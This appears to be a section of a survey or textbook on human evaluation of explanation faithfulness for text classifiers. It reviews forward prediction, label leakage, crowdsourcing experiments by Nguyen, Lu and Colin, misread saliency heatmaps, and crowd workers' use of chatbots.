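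This rule applies to the experiment by Lu and colleagues, who showed crowd workers only the top-ranked words of a text and counted a guess as right if it matched the text's true label. Using the true label made no practical difference in their main experiment, because the model had classified every text correctly. But suppose the model labels a business article "sports" because the word "goal" appears several times. A faithful explanation would highlight "goal" and lead workers to guess "sports", which would be marked wrong. Lu and colleagues also tested misclassified texts, and took the low scores there as a sign that the explanations had exposed the model's errors. A low score can't count against a method on some texts and for it on others unless other evidence shows what the model relied on.

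Their third rule concerns user performance. Suppose a model helps someone answer questions, and its explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. If the model is right 80 times out of 100, a user who always accepts its answers makes 20 mistakes, while a user who has learned to distrust highlighted punctuation can spot all 20. The explanations are very useful even though Jacovi and Goldberg designed them to be false.

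A milder version of this can happen in practice. According to Yu and colleagues, evaluators mostly found ChatGPT's summaries helpful when the model's prediction was right and unhelpful when it was wrong. For wrong predictions, the summary usually reported no relation between the text and the group of training examples. A user who treated that message as a warning would probably make better decisions, whether or not the model had relied on that group.

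### What each task can show

Researchers give people quite different tasks under the heading of human evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations by who does what:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, usually without special expertise, a simplified task.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human experiment and computes a stand-in for quality. AOPC belongs here.

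Most of the tasks used for text explanations are human-grounded:

| Task | What counts as the right answer | What a good result shows | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating explanations or choosing between them | Nothing | People find the explanation convincing or helpful | Human-grounded |
| Agreement with human rationales | Words that annotators marked | The explanation resembles the reasons people would give | Functionally grounded, using human annotations |
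| Guessing a text's label from selected words | The true label | The words are informative about the text | Human-grounded |
| Forward prediction | The model's label for the same text | The explanation conveys what the model answered | Human-grounded |
| Predicting the model on new inputs | The model's label for an unseen text | People have learned something about the model's behaviour | Human-grounded |

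Agreement with human rationales is a borderline case of human evaluation, since people mark the words once and a computer then does the comparisons. Ratings can still be useful if the question is precise. Yu and colleagues asked separately whether an explanation was accurate and whether it was relevant to the task, so that a true but useless summary wouldn't get the same ratings as a false one.

Only the last two tasks in the table compare people's answers with the model's. None of the five tasks, as usually run, is application-grounded. Neely and colleagues describe a setting that would be, in which moderators on a social network review appeals against the automatic removal of posts. An experiment there would measure whether highlighted passages help the moderators make better decisions.

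### Forward prediction

Forward prediction is the best reply to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection. People see a text and its explanation and guess what the model answered. Each guess is scored against the model's output rather than a gold label, and people's opinions of the explanation don't affect the score.

Jacovi and Goldberg's position on asking people to guess a model's decision from an explanation is not entirely clear. They list this method among existing ways to test whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the model, and cite Nguyen's experiment as an example. But they also say that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, which would rule the method out if a guess counts as a judgement.

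One difficulty is that people can often guess the model's label without any explanation. Suppose a two-label sentiment classifier is right on 90% of reviews and readers are right on 95%, with unrelated errors. Readers who ignore the explanation and judge the review themselves will match the classifier $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$ of the time. If readers match it 88% of the time with the explanation, the explanation has added only two percentage points. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy with and without explanations, and include enough texts that the model got wrong. Even then, Lyu and colleagues doubt that people can fully set aside their own view of the right answer.

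Label leakage is more damaging. An explanation leaks the label when it reveals the model's answer but nothing true about how the model reached it. In the extreme case, the explanation is the label itself. A subtler case occurs in tasks where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. If a written explanation contains the word "not", the answer is very likely "contradiction", regardless of the rest of the explanation.

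Word highlights can also leak the classifier's answer. A program could read only the text and the classifier's label, then use a dictionary of emotional words to highlight whichever word best fits that label. For "Marlow has made another dull thriller", labelled negative, it would highlight "dull", and people would correctly guess "negative". The program would do well on most ordinary reviews, but its highlights wouldn't show why the classifier chose the label, because it never examines the classifier's weights or tests how the classifier responds to changes in the text.

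A failure in forward prediction is also hard to interpret, because people may guess wrongly when the explanation is unfaithful or when they can't understand a faithful one. Readers who see "Marlow" highlighted and don't know that the model treats the name as negative may well guess wrongly, or base their guess on "dull" instead.

Even a good explanation can leak the answer, since it is hard to explain why two sentences contradict each other without using a negative word. Lyu and colleagues describe several ways to allow for leakage. Leakage-adjusted simulatability averages the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then weights the two averages equally. If 90 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while 10 don't and raise it by 2, the ordinary average is 36.2 points and the adjusted one is 21. If all the explanations leak, there is only one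 group and the adjustment has no effect. Another measure, REV, scores an explanation by how much information it adds to the text and the label, so one that merely restates the answer scores low. However, the added information may not be true of the model.

### Predicting the model on new inputs

A stronger remedy is to remove the explanation before the test. Colin and colleagues did this with image classifiers. Participants first studied examples, each with the model's label and an explanation, then predicted the model's labels for new images without explanations. At that stage they couldn't rely on a label leaked by the explanation, and liking the explanation didn't help, so to predict well they must have learned a rule that applied to new images.

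The same design would separate the two explanations of the Marlow model. Suppose one group has learned from highlights that "dull" and "gripping" decide the label, and another has learned that the director's name does. Okafor is a director whom the model has nothing against:

| New text | Model's label | Guess of the "dull" group | Guess of the "Marlow" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow has made a dull comedy | Negative | Negative | Negative |
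| Marlow has made a gripping comedy | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Okafor has made a dull comedy | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Okafor has made a gripping comedy | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The faithful explanation leads to four correct guesses and the unfaithful one to two. Only the middle two texts distinguish them. If the test contained only dull Marlow films and gripping Okafor films, both groups would score 100%.

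Colin and colleagues turn such results into a score by dividing by the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without explanations:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{guess matches model, after } K \text{ examples with explanations})}{P(\text{guess matches model, after } K \text{ examples without explanations})}$$

Suppose people without explanations would judge the four texts by their adjectives and get two right. The "Marlow" explanations then have a utility of 2, and the "dull" explanations have a utility of 1, which means they don't help. Colin and colleagues repeat the measurement for several values of $K$ and combine the results into one number.

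Three features of the experiment help prevent misleading results. Each person took part either with or without explanations, because anyone who did both would have had extra practice. Participants never saw the true labels, which might have distracted them from the model's. A control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of each image but contained no information about the model. Comparing results with this group's helps show whether the explanations taught people something or merely made them look harder.

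A good score still shows only that people can predict the model's output. If every Marlow film in the test were a thriller and nobody else had made one, people could learn a rule from an explanation that highlighted "thriller", and it would work as well as the true one. Researchers who think of such a coincidence can break it by editing the test texts, for example by changing a Marlow film to a comedy. Unlike many deletions, this edit leaves an ordinary sentence.

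Doshi-Velez and Kim describe another task, counterfactual simulation, that tests reasons more directly. People see the text, the explanation and the model's answer, and say what would have to change for the answer to be different. Someone who saw "dull" highlighted would probably replace it with "gripping". When a researcher runs the model on the edited sentence, the model still classifies it as negative. Because people are already shown the model's answer, an explanation that leaks it has no advantage.

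### Which claims human evidence supports

Ratings and preferences are direct evidence of plausibility. Lyu and colleagues consider such evaluation crucial, because the purpose of an explanation is to help an audience understand the model, but they object when researchers present it as evidence of faithfulness. Agreement with human rationales is less direct evidence of plausibility, because a reader may be convinced by words that the annotators didn't mark.

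Human evidence can also support a claim that explanations are useful, but only for a specific task. If moderators decide appeals more accurately with highlighted passages than without them, the highlights are useful for that task. They might not help a developer find a bias in the model, because a false explanation could lead the developer to investigate the wrong word. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing a method with explanations that people have written for the same task, which shows how much a good explanation could help.

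For faithfulness, human evidence counts for something when the experiment meets these conditions:

- The score compares people's answers with the model's output and not with the true label.
- People make their predictions on new or edited texts, without seeing an explanation or the model's label for those texts.
- The texts include cases in which the likely reasons for a label lead to different predictions.
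- Other groups study the same examples with no explanations or with uninformative ones.

Success under these conditions is evidence that the explanations together conveyed something true about how the model behaves. It doesn't show that any single explanation is faithful, and failure may only mean that the explanations were too hard to follow. Lyu and colleagues recommend tests like this but prefer to leave people out, either by deriving predictions from the explanation itself or by training another model to make them. Leaving people out isn't clearly better, because a second model can pick up cues that no person would notice, such as a punctuation mark that always accompanies one label.

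For a method such as Integrated Directional Gradients, human ratings could show whether readers find a diagram of phrases clearer than a list of words, which AOPC can't measure. But to find out whether the model relied on those phrases, a researcher would have to change the phrases or the model's internal values and see how the output changes.

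## What crowdsourcing experiments found

In the second half of her 2018 paper, Nguyen compared AOPC directly with human judgement of the same explanations. She knew of no earlier work that had made this comparison.

### Guessing what the classifier answered

Nguyen showed crowd workers a newsgroup post or a film review with 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked which label her neural network had given it. A guess counted as correct if it matched the network's label, even when the network was wrong. The instructions and test questions included some wrong predictions so that workers would understand that they had to guess the network's label rather than the true one. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

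The highlighted words were either random or the words ranked highest by LIME (with 500 or 5,000 altered copies), word omission or plain gradients. Five workers judged each combination of text, method and number of highlighted words. In total, 406 workers made 7,200 judgements about the posts and 445 made 8,100 about the reviews.

The network classified 83.2% of the test reviews and 93.9% of the posts correctly, so a random sample would have contained few mistakes. Nguyen therefore selected up to 50 correct and up to 50 incorrect predictions of each label. The network had misclassified 62 of the resulting 162 reviews and 44 of the 144 posts. A worker who ignored the highlights and always recognised the text's true label would have matched the network on only 62% of the reviews and 69% of the posts.

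| Highlighted words | Reviews: correct guesses | Reviews: confidence | Posts: correct guesses | Posts: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 3.40 | 61.6% | 3.52 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 3.56 | 74.0% | 3.64 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 3.67 | 76.1% | 3.67 |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 3.69 | 74.4% | 3.62 |
| Plain gradients | 85.1% | 3.70 | 79.0% | 3.69 |

With real explanations, workers beat the 62% mark on reviews by 18 to 25 points, so they must have learned something about the network from the highlights. On posts, they beat the 69% mark by only 5 to 10 points. The gap between real and random highlights is larger than these margins, but it may exaggerate the benefit because random highlights can mislead people. The experiment didn't include a group that saw the texts without highlights, so it can't show whether this happened.

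The network's mistakes are the most informative cases, because workers can't predict them just by judging the text themselves. On positive reviews that the network had called negative, workers matched the network 36% of the time with random highlights and 77% of the time with highlights from word omission. When the network was right, the choice of highlights sometimes made little difference. For correctly classified posts from one of the two newsgroups, workers who saw ten random words guessed right 66.4% of the time, compared with 65.2% for word omission.

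For the three real methods other than LIME with 500 copies, highlighting 20 words instead of 10 raised accuracy by two to four points on posts but lowered it by one to three points on reviews. This fits Nguyen's suggestion that a few words are often enough to determine a review's sentiment, while the evidence for a topic is more spread out.

### How closely the guesses followed AOPC

AOPC and the crowdsourcing results gave almost the same ranking of the methods on the reviews. They agreed less on the posts, where word omission had the highest AOPC but workers did better with plain gradients and with LIME using 5,000 copies.

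Nguyen also calculated the share of workers who guessed the network's label from each explanation, and correlated it with AOPC and the switching point. If these measures are consistent with the workers' results, the correlation should be positive for AOPC and negative for the switching point, because a lower switching point is better.

| Network's prediction | Reviews: AOPC | Reviews: switching point | Posts: AOPC | Posts: switching point |
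|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 0.156 | −0.144 | −0.161 | 0.134 |
| True negative | 0.153 | −0.195 | −0.027 | −0.203 |
| False positive | 0.290 | −0.076 | 0.172 | −0.076 |
| False negative | 0.367 | −0.283 | 0.343 | −0.181 |

The paper's abstract overstates the correlation by calling it moderate. The largest is 0.367, eleven of the sixteen are below 0.2 in absolute value, and both correlations for true positives among the posts have the wrong sign. The correlations also appear to include the random explanations, which score badly on both measures, so the agreement among real methods may be even weaker. However, the crowd's accuracy on each explanation is based on only five guesses, and the resulting noise tends to push correlations towards zero.

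Nguyen suggests that the network relied on accidental features of the posts, which may have confused the workers. For example, it confidently assigned a post from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary", "question" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity group. Deleting a small share of the words changed the label, so the explanation scored well on the switching point. But most of these words mean nothing in particular to a reader, and the post was plainly about atheism, so the workers guessed "atheism". The highlights for one misclassified review included "quentin" and "clint", which the network had learned to associate with praise, and most workers guessed wrong. Both explanations may well have been faithful, but they weren't plausible.

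The network's confidence also hides part of the relationship. High confidence tends to lower AOPC, but it makes the network's answer easier for workers to guess. Nguyen therefore fitted a regression to the 1,620 explanations of reviews:

$$\text{share of correct guesses} \approx 0.222 + 0.543\,\text{AOPC} + 0.395\,c + b$$

Here $c$ is the network's confidence and $b$ depends on the outcome: 0 for false negatives, 0.079 for false positives, 0.119 for true negatives and 0.171 for true positives. For two explanations with the same confidence and outcome, an AOPC higher by 0.1 goes with about five more correct guesses per hundred. With confidence and AOPC equal, true positives get about 17 more correct guesses per hundred than false negatives. That is more than the equation predicts from the average AOPC gap between random words and the best method. The equation accounts for only 13% of the variation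 in the workers' accuracy, or 18% when the switching point replaces AOPC. The pattern was weaker on the posts.

The clearest link between AOPC and the crowd comes from an experiment in which Nguyen deliberately damaged good explanations. She took the top ten words according to plain gradients for each review and replaced some of them with random words:

| Random words among the ten | AOPC | Correct guesses |
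|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 65% |

AOPC and the crowd's accuracy both fall at every step. Workers evidently used the highlights, and both measures detect a serious loss of quality. But on the posts, AOPC couldn't predict which of two good methods people would find more informative.

### Recognising a text from a few words

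Lu and colleagues tested seven attribution methods and a random baseline on BERT classifiers, using 100 film reviews from IMDB and 100 articles from AG News, which has four topics. The classifiers had labelled all 200 texts correctly. Workers saw only a text's top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original positions, with a dot in place of each hidden word, and chose a label or "I don't know". Five workers did each task, and a text counted as recognised if the true label received more votes than any other answer.

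The abstract's total of 800 workers covers two experiments. The method section's figure of 400 is for the first, which had 8,000 tasks with five answers each and 100 tasks per worker. The other 400 workers took part in the second experiment, which used texts that the classifiers had got wrong.

A method's overall score is a weighted average of $p_{jk}$, the share of texts that workers recognised from the top $k$ words according to method $j$:

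$$s_j = \sum_k w_k\,p_{jk}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{l} p_{il}}{K^2 \sum_i p_{ik}}$$

$K$ is the number of different word counts, which is five here. The weight is larger for word counts at which all the methods do badly. On the reviews, results with five words have a weight of 0.235 and those with 40 words have 0.180.

The table also gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Lu and colleagues copied from earlier work on IMDB:

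| Method | AG News: workers | IMDB: workers | IMDB: comprehensiveness | IMDB: sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.0 | 82.3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradients | 72.9 | 79.5 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Attention, all layers | 76.9 | 78.5 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Attention, last layer | 72.8 | 66.9 | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | 68.1 | 53.5 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 71.5 | 52.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
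| Random | 64.1 | 42.9 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 62.9 | 39.0 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

DeepLIFT traces the output back through the network's hidden units to the input. Random words score below 50 on IMDB, although there are only two labels, because "I don't know" never counts as correct. They score higher on AG News, probably because even a few words can reveal the topic.

Showing workers more words did not always help. Sometimes they recognised a text from a few words but failed when shown more, which Lu and colleagues call a "flip". Flips occurred in 28 of the 100 reviews for Integrated Gradients and in 54 for LIME. Workers recognised one negative review from 5 and 10 words, which included "problem", but not from 20, 30 or 40. Lu and colleagues attribute flips to the fact that a single word can change how a text reads. Some flips must be due to chance, though, because different workers saw each word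 count.

### What the comparison with deletion metrics is worth

LIME scored best on both deletion metrics but worst with the workers, below even random words. Lu and colleagues conclude that a method that does well on automatic metrics won't necessarily do well with people.

Most of the disagreement between the workers' results and the faithfulness metrics comes from LIME. The rank correlation between the workers' results and comprehensiveness is 0.13 across the seven rows with both kinds of score, but it rises to 0.81 when LIME is excluded. The correlation with sufficiency rises from zero to 0.60.

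LIME may have done badly with the workers because it was run poorly. Lu and colleagues used a software library's default settings and don't report how many altered copies of each text LIME had, which made a considerable difference in Nguyen's experiments. LIME's top 40 words also overlapped with those of every other method by 28% to 30%, an oddly uniform range that a nearly random ranking might produce. The deletion scores come from someone else's LIME explanations, which may have been much better. Lu and colleagues suggest that LIME and DeepLIFT did badly because they calculate scores on embeddings rather than words, but Integrated Gradients does too, and it ranked first.

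The agreements are no more conclusive, because they cover so few methods. The workers' ranking matched that of Recursive ROAR, which retrains the model after each round of masking, but only three methods had scores on both. Two unrelated rankings of three methods match one time in six. Two other metrics also matched the workers' ranking, but each had scores for only two methods and so had a 50% chance of matching by luck.

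To measure the relationship properly, researchers would have to compute the deletion scores on the same explanations that the workers saw, as Nguyen did.

### The model's label and the true label

The two experiments also differ in what counts as a correct answer. Nguyen uses the network's label, while Lu and colleagues use the text's true label.

A program that never runs the classifier could still do very well with Lu and colleagues' workers. It would count how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews and highlight the most one-sided words, such as "dreadful" and "masterpiece", which usually reveal a review's true label. Its highlights would be the same even if the classifier relied on directors' names or review length. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relied on directors' names would highlight "Spielberg", and workers who saw only that name might well choose "I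 don't know".

Nguyen's design limits this advantage by including many of the network's mistakes. If the program's words always conveyed the true label, workers would match the network on 62% of her reviews and 69% of her posts. All the real methods did better, which is evidence that their highlights conveyed something specific to the network.

For Lu and colleagues, the choice of label matters only in the experiment on misclassified texts, where a guess that matched the classifier counted as wrong. These are the numbers of texts out of 100 that workers recognised from five words:

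| Method | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19 | 15 |
| Attention, all layers | 15 | 24 |
| Attention, last layer | 12 | 22 |
| Plain gradients | 33 | 29 |
| Gradient × input | 28 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21 | 50 |
| DeepLIFT | 29 | 28 |
| LIME | 14 | 18 |

Lu and colleagues single out the 50 for Integrated Gradients on AG News as a strong result. They suggest that the method may have highlighted important words that the model could still learn to use. But an explanation that highlights words the model failed to use is unfaithful. By Nguyen's standard, these 50 explanations failed, because they led workers to a topic that the classifier had rejected. (It also matters whether the methods were explaining the predicted label or the true one, which the paper doesn't specify.)

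The remaining texts can't automatically be counted as successes by the other standard. When workers didn't recognise a review, they may have chosen the classifier's label, tied, or mostly answered "I don't know", and the published totals combine these outcomes.

### Learning to predict an image classifier

Both text experiments showed people the highlighted words while they answered, which makes leakage possible. A worker who sees a word such as "terrific" can guess "positive" from the word alone, and deleting it lowers the network's score for "positive". Some of the agreement between Nguyen's workers and AOPC may therefore come from the ordinary meaning of the words rather than from anything the workers learned about the network.

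Colin and colleagues avoided this in their image experiments by hiding the explanations during the test. They collected data from 1,150 participants and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening. There were three tasks:

- Wolves and huskies, where the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- Leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart.
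- Red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, which the classifier often confused.

In the first and third tasks, the classifier had misclassified half of the images shown, so anyone who simply named the animal would be right only half the time.

These are the utility scores, where 1 means that people did no better than a group without explanations:

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
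|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers, and occlusion covers one patch at a time, much as word omission removes one word. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no explanation on both of the first two tasks, and no method helped on the fox task. After the last training session on wolves and huskies, people who had studied Grad-CAM explanations correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's labels, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no explanations.

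Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a pixel-deletion metric and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. On the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this metric. Two other faithfulness metrics predicted utility no better.

This is weaker evidence against deletion metrics than it may appear, because there are only six methods per task and the deletion scores come from different classifiers, whose attainable scores may have different limits. An explanation can also be faithful but too hard to learn from. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, the viewer doesn't know whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or colour.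 The highlighted regions looked more alike across the two classes in the fox task than they did for most methods in the other tasks, which supports this explanation.

Highlighted words have less of this problem, because highlighting "dull" shows both where the classifier's evidence is and what it is. But highlighting "Marlow" doesn't show whether the name counts for or against the film. The image results therefore don't apply directly to text, though they show that a better deletion score doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

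In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to rate explanations of image classifiers and trained a network to predict the ratings. When they chose the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image, average faithfulness was 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the explanations. Choosing by predicted rating therefore made little difference to faithfulness. But when they used the predicted ratings alone to generate heatmaps, some marked regions that had no basis in the classifier's behaviour and left out others that did matter.

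### Recent studies of text

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 collect both automatic scores and human judgements, but most don't ask people to predict the model's output.

*ICE* (2026) compares a faithfulness score based on altering the text with agreement between explanations and human rationales. It takes the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and calculates

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R_{\text{attr}} \cap R_{\text{human}}|}{|R_{\text{attr}} \cup R_{\text{human}}|}$$

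where $R_{\text{attr}}$ contains those tokens and $R_{\text{human}}$ contains the ones that people marked. On e-SNLI, with language models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the correlation between this overlap and the faithfulness score was smaller than 0.04 in size for every model. With about 400 texts per model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it can't rule out a weaker one.

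The near-zero result is consistent with Nguyen's positive correlations, because her workers were trying to guess the network's answer, while the e-SNLI annotators marked words without reference to any model. One would expect this result if agreement with human rationales measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The result can also depend on which deletion metric researchers use. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained hate-speech classifiers to pay attention to words that people had marked, using several versions of two training methods. These two had the best results on HateXplain:

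| Version | Agreement with marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest comprehensiveness | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Highest agreement with people | 0.681 | 0.406 | −0.033 |

Of the two versions, the one that agreed more with people had better sufficiency but worse comprehensiveness. Because the versions are different models, part of either gap may come from differences in the scores each model can reach. Muscato and colleagues also asked people to evaluate explanations on HateXplain and found that their judgements were highly subjective and that they often disagreed with each other.

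Human ratings may not detect a difference between models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trains language models so that their written explanations depend on the same parts of the input as their answers. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the retrained ones. Both averages were so close to the maximum that the ratings had little room to show an improvement. The paper uses the ratings only to check that retraining hadn't made the explanations worse, because annotators can't see which parts of the input a model relied on.

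The mismatch extends beyond word scores to counterfactual explanations, which present a changed input for which the model would give a different answer. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings were generally small and varied widely between datasets, and that combining several metrics did not reliably predict the ratings any better.

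Researchers have also continued to use forward prediction, sometimes with language models in place of people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models to test models' written explanations. It treats forward prediction as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the prediction. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that a language model's predictions can stay the same whatever the explanation, because the model relies on prior knowledge of the task. Some of Nguyen's workers probably did much the same when they judged the text themselves instead of using the highlights.

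## How far crowd workers' answers can be trusted

Crowd workers can give misleading results even when asked the right question. They may misread the highlights, click without thinking or get a chatbot to answer for them. In a study of only 100 texts, two equally good explanation methods can also score several points apart by chance.

### Misread highlights

Researchers usually display a feature attribution as a heatmap, in which a darker background means a word mattered more to the model. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* tests whether people read heatmaps this way. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, each saw 150 short review sentences with the words highlighted in shades of red. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so a word's shade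 was the only correct basis for its rating.

A statistical analysis of 7,442 ratings found that shade had by far the strongest effect, but five other factors also influenced the ratings:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, then fell.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- A word's rating depended on how its shade ranked among the others in the sentence.
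- Ratings crept up as the experiment went on.

Positive and negative words affected the ratings, which suggests that workers partly rated how much a word would have mattered to them. One worker gave a full stop 3 out of 7 because it made no sense for a full stop to be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

The paper reports test statistics of 729 for shade and between 1.6 and 4.4 for the other five factors, but it doesn't give the effects in rating points. The statistics measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of each effect. In the plots, though, the effect of shade also covers by far the widest range.

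The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with real Integrated Gradients scores on English reviews. Only word length distorted answers in all three experiments. In the first two, sentence length also distorted answers, and answers drifted over time. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German experiment.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the shade of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. In their study, 64 workers saw Wikipedia sentences shaded at random, and another 36 saw sentences shaded by SHAP scores. With random shades, a darker "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A darker neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, only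 the right-hand neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect, so the exact pattern is uncertain. The effects were again much weaker than that of the word's own shade (test statistics of at most 1.5, against 581 for the word's own shade with random shades).

These distortions don't necessarily cancel out when a researcher compares two methods on the same text. For "The plot was not entertaining", one method may shade "not" darkest and another "entertaining". Readers will tend to underrate "not" because it is short, which puts the first method at a disadvantage even if it is more faithful.

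*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* also tests two corrections. The first uses the earlier ratings to predict which words people will overrate or underrate, then lightens or darkens those words. The second replaces the shading with a bar chart, so long words no longer get larger patches of colour. Sixty new workers saw 50 sentences in each format, including the ordinary heatmap.

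Bar charts removed the effect of word length on ratings. Colour correction removed the drift in ratings over time, but it replaced the word-length effect with a different, equally distorting one. Neither correction fixed most of the other problems. Bar charts also lowered ratings overall and colour correction raised them, so ratings from studies with different displays aren't directly comparable. A simpler remedy for drift is to show the methods in a random order so that none of them always comes last. Jacovi and colleagues did not test a correction for the effect of neighbouring words, but they question whether researchers should keep presenting explanations word by word.

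### Careless workers

Some workers click through a task to collect the payment. An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, hidden among the real ones to catch people who aren't reading. Jacovi and colleagues gave each worker three checks and excluded anyone who failed one. In the experiment with random shades, 12 of the 76 recruited workers failed, although all of them had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. Everyone passed in the SHAP experiment.

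Attention checks miss some careless workers. Someone who clicks at random has a one-in-eight chance of passing three checks with two options each. The checks also can't detect a worker who reads every sentence carefully but rates the words by personal opinion.

Filtering by completion time removes only the most blatant guessers. Lu and colleagues discarded submissions from workers who finished 100 tasks in under two minutes or always chose "I don't know". A worker who guessed for three minutes could have passed these checks, even though the average time was about 18 minutes.

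Taking a majority vote over repeated labels reduces random errors but amplifies errors that most workers share. Suppose five workers choose between two labels, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 84% of the time. But if misleading highlights reduce each worker's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting also hides uncertainty, because a vote of three to two counts the same as a unanimous one.

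Lu and colleagues also had members of their own laboratory repeat 100 tasks from each dataset. Their results agreed with the crowd's on 86% of the film-review tasks and 93% of the news tasks. This is good evidence that the crowd's answers weren't mostly random, but both groups could have made the same errors because they saw the same few words.

### Workers who use chatbots

Since ChatGPT's release, workers have also been able to hand their tasks to a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) estimated, from only 46 summaries of medical abstracts, that MTurk workers had used one for 33% to 46% of them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then found a rate of about a third among 168 workers on Prolific, a platform designed for research.

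In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers directly asked some not to use language models and showed them the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Together, these measures reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one was unreliable. Of 31 workers who left clear traces, such as pasted fragments of the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it.

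More recent estimates vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk, who either admitted using a language model or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate for Prolific in 2025. Comparing 928 people's keystrokes with their submitted answers showed that about 9% had probably got their text from a chatbot or another outside source.

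Broader definitions of language model use give higher figures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but people also copy and paste for innocent reasons. According to Stanford's business school, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models for some of their survey work, though the share in any one survey may be lower.

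Chatbots that complete whole surveys seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The researchers suspect the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts, because those answers were poor, while real chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures. But Prolific funded the work and built the tool, which outside researchers can't test.

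Answers written by language models are often hard to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors can recognise answers written entirely by a language model but do little better than chance when an automated agent completes the survey in the role of a particular person. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers reported seeing some from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% did, which suggests that less experienced researchers may be missing them.

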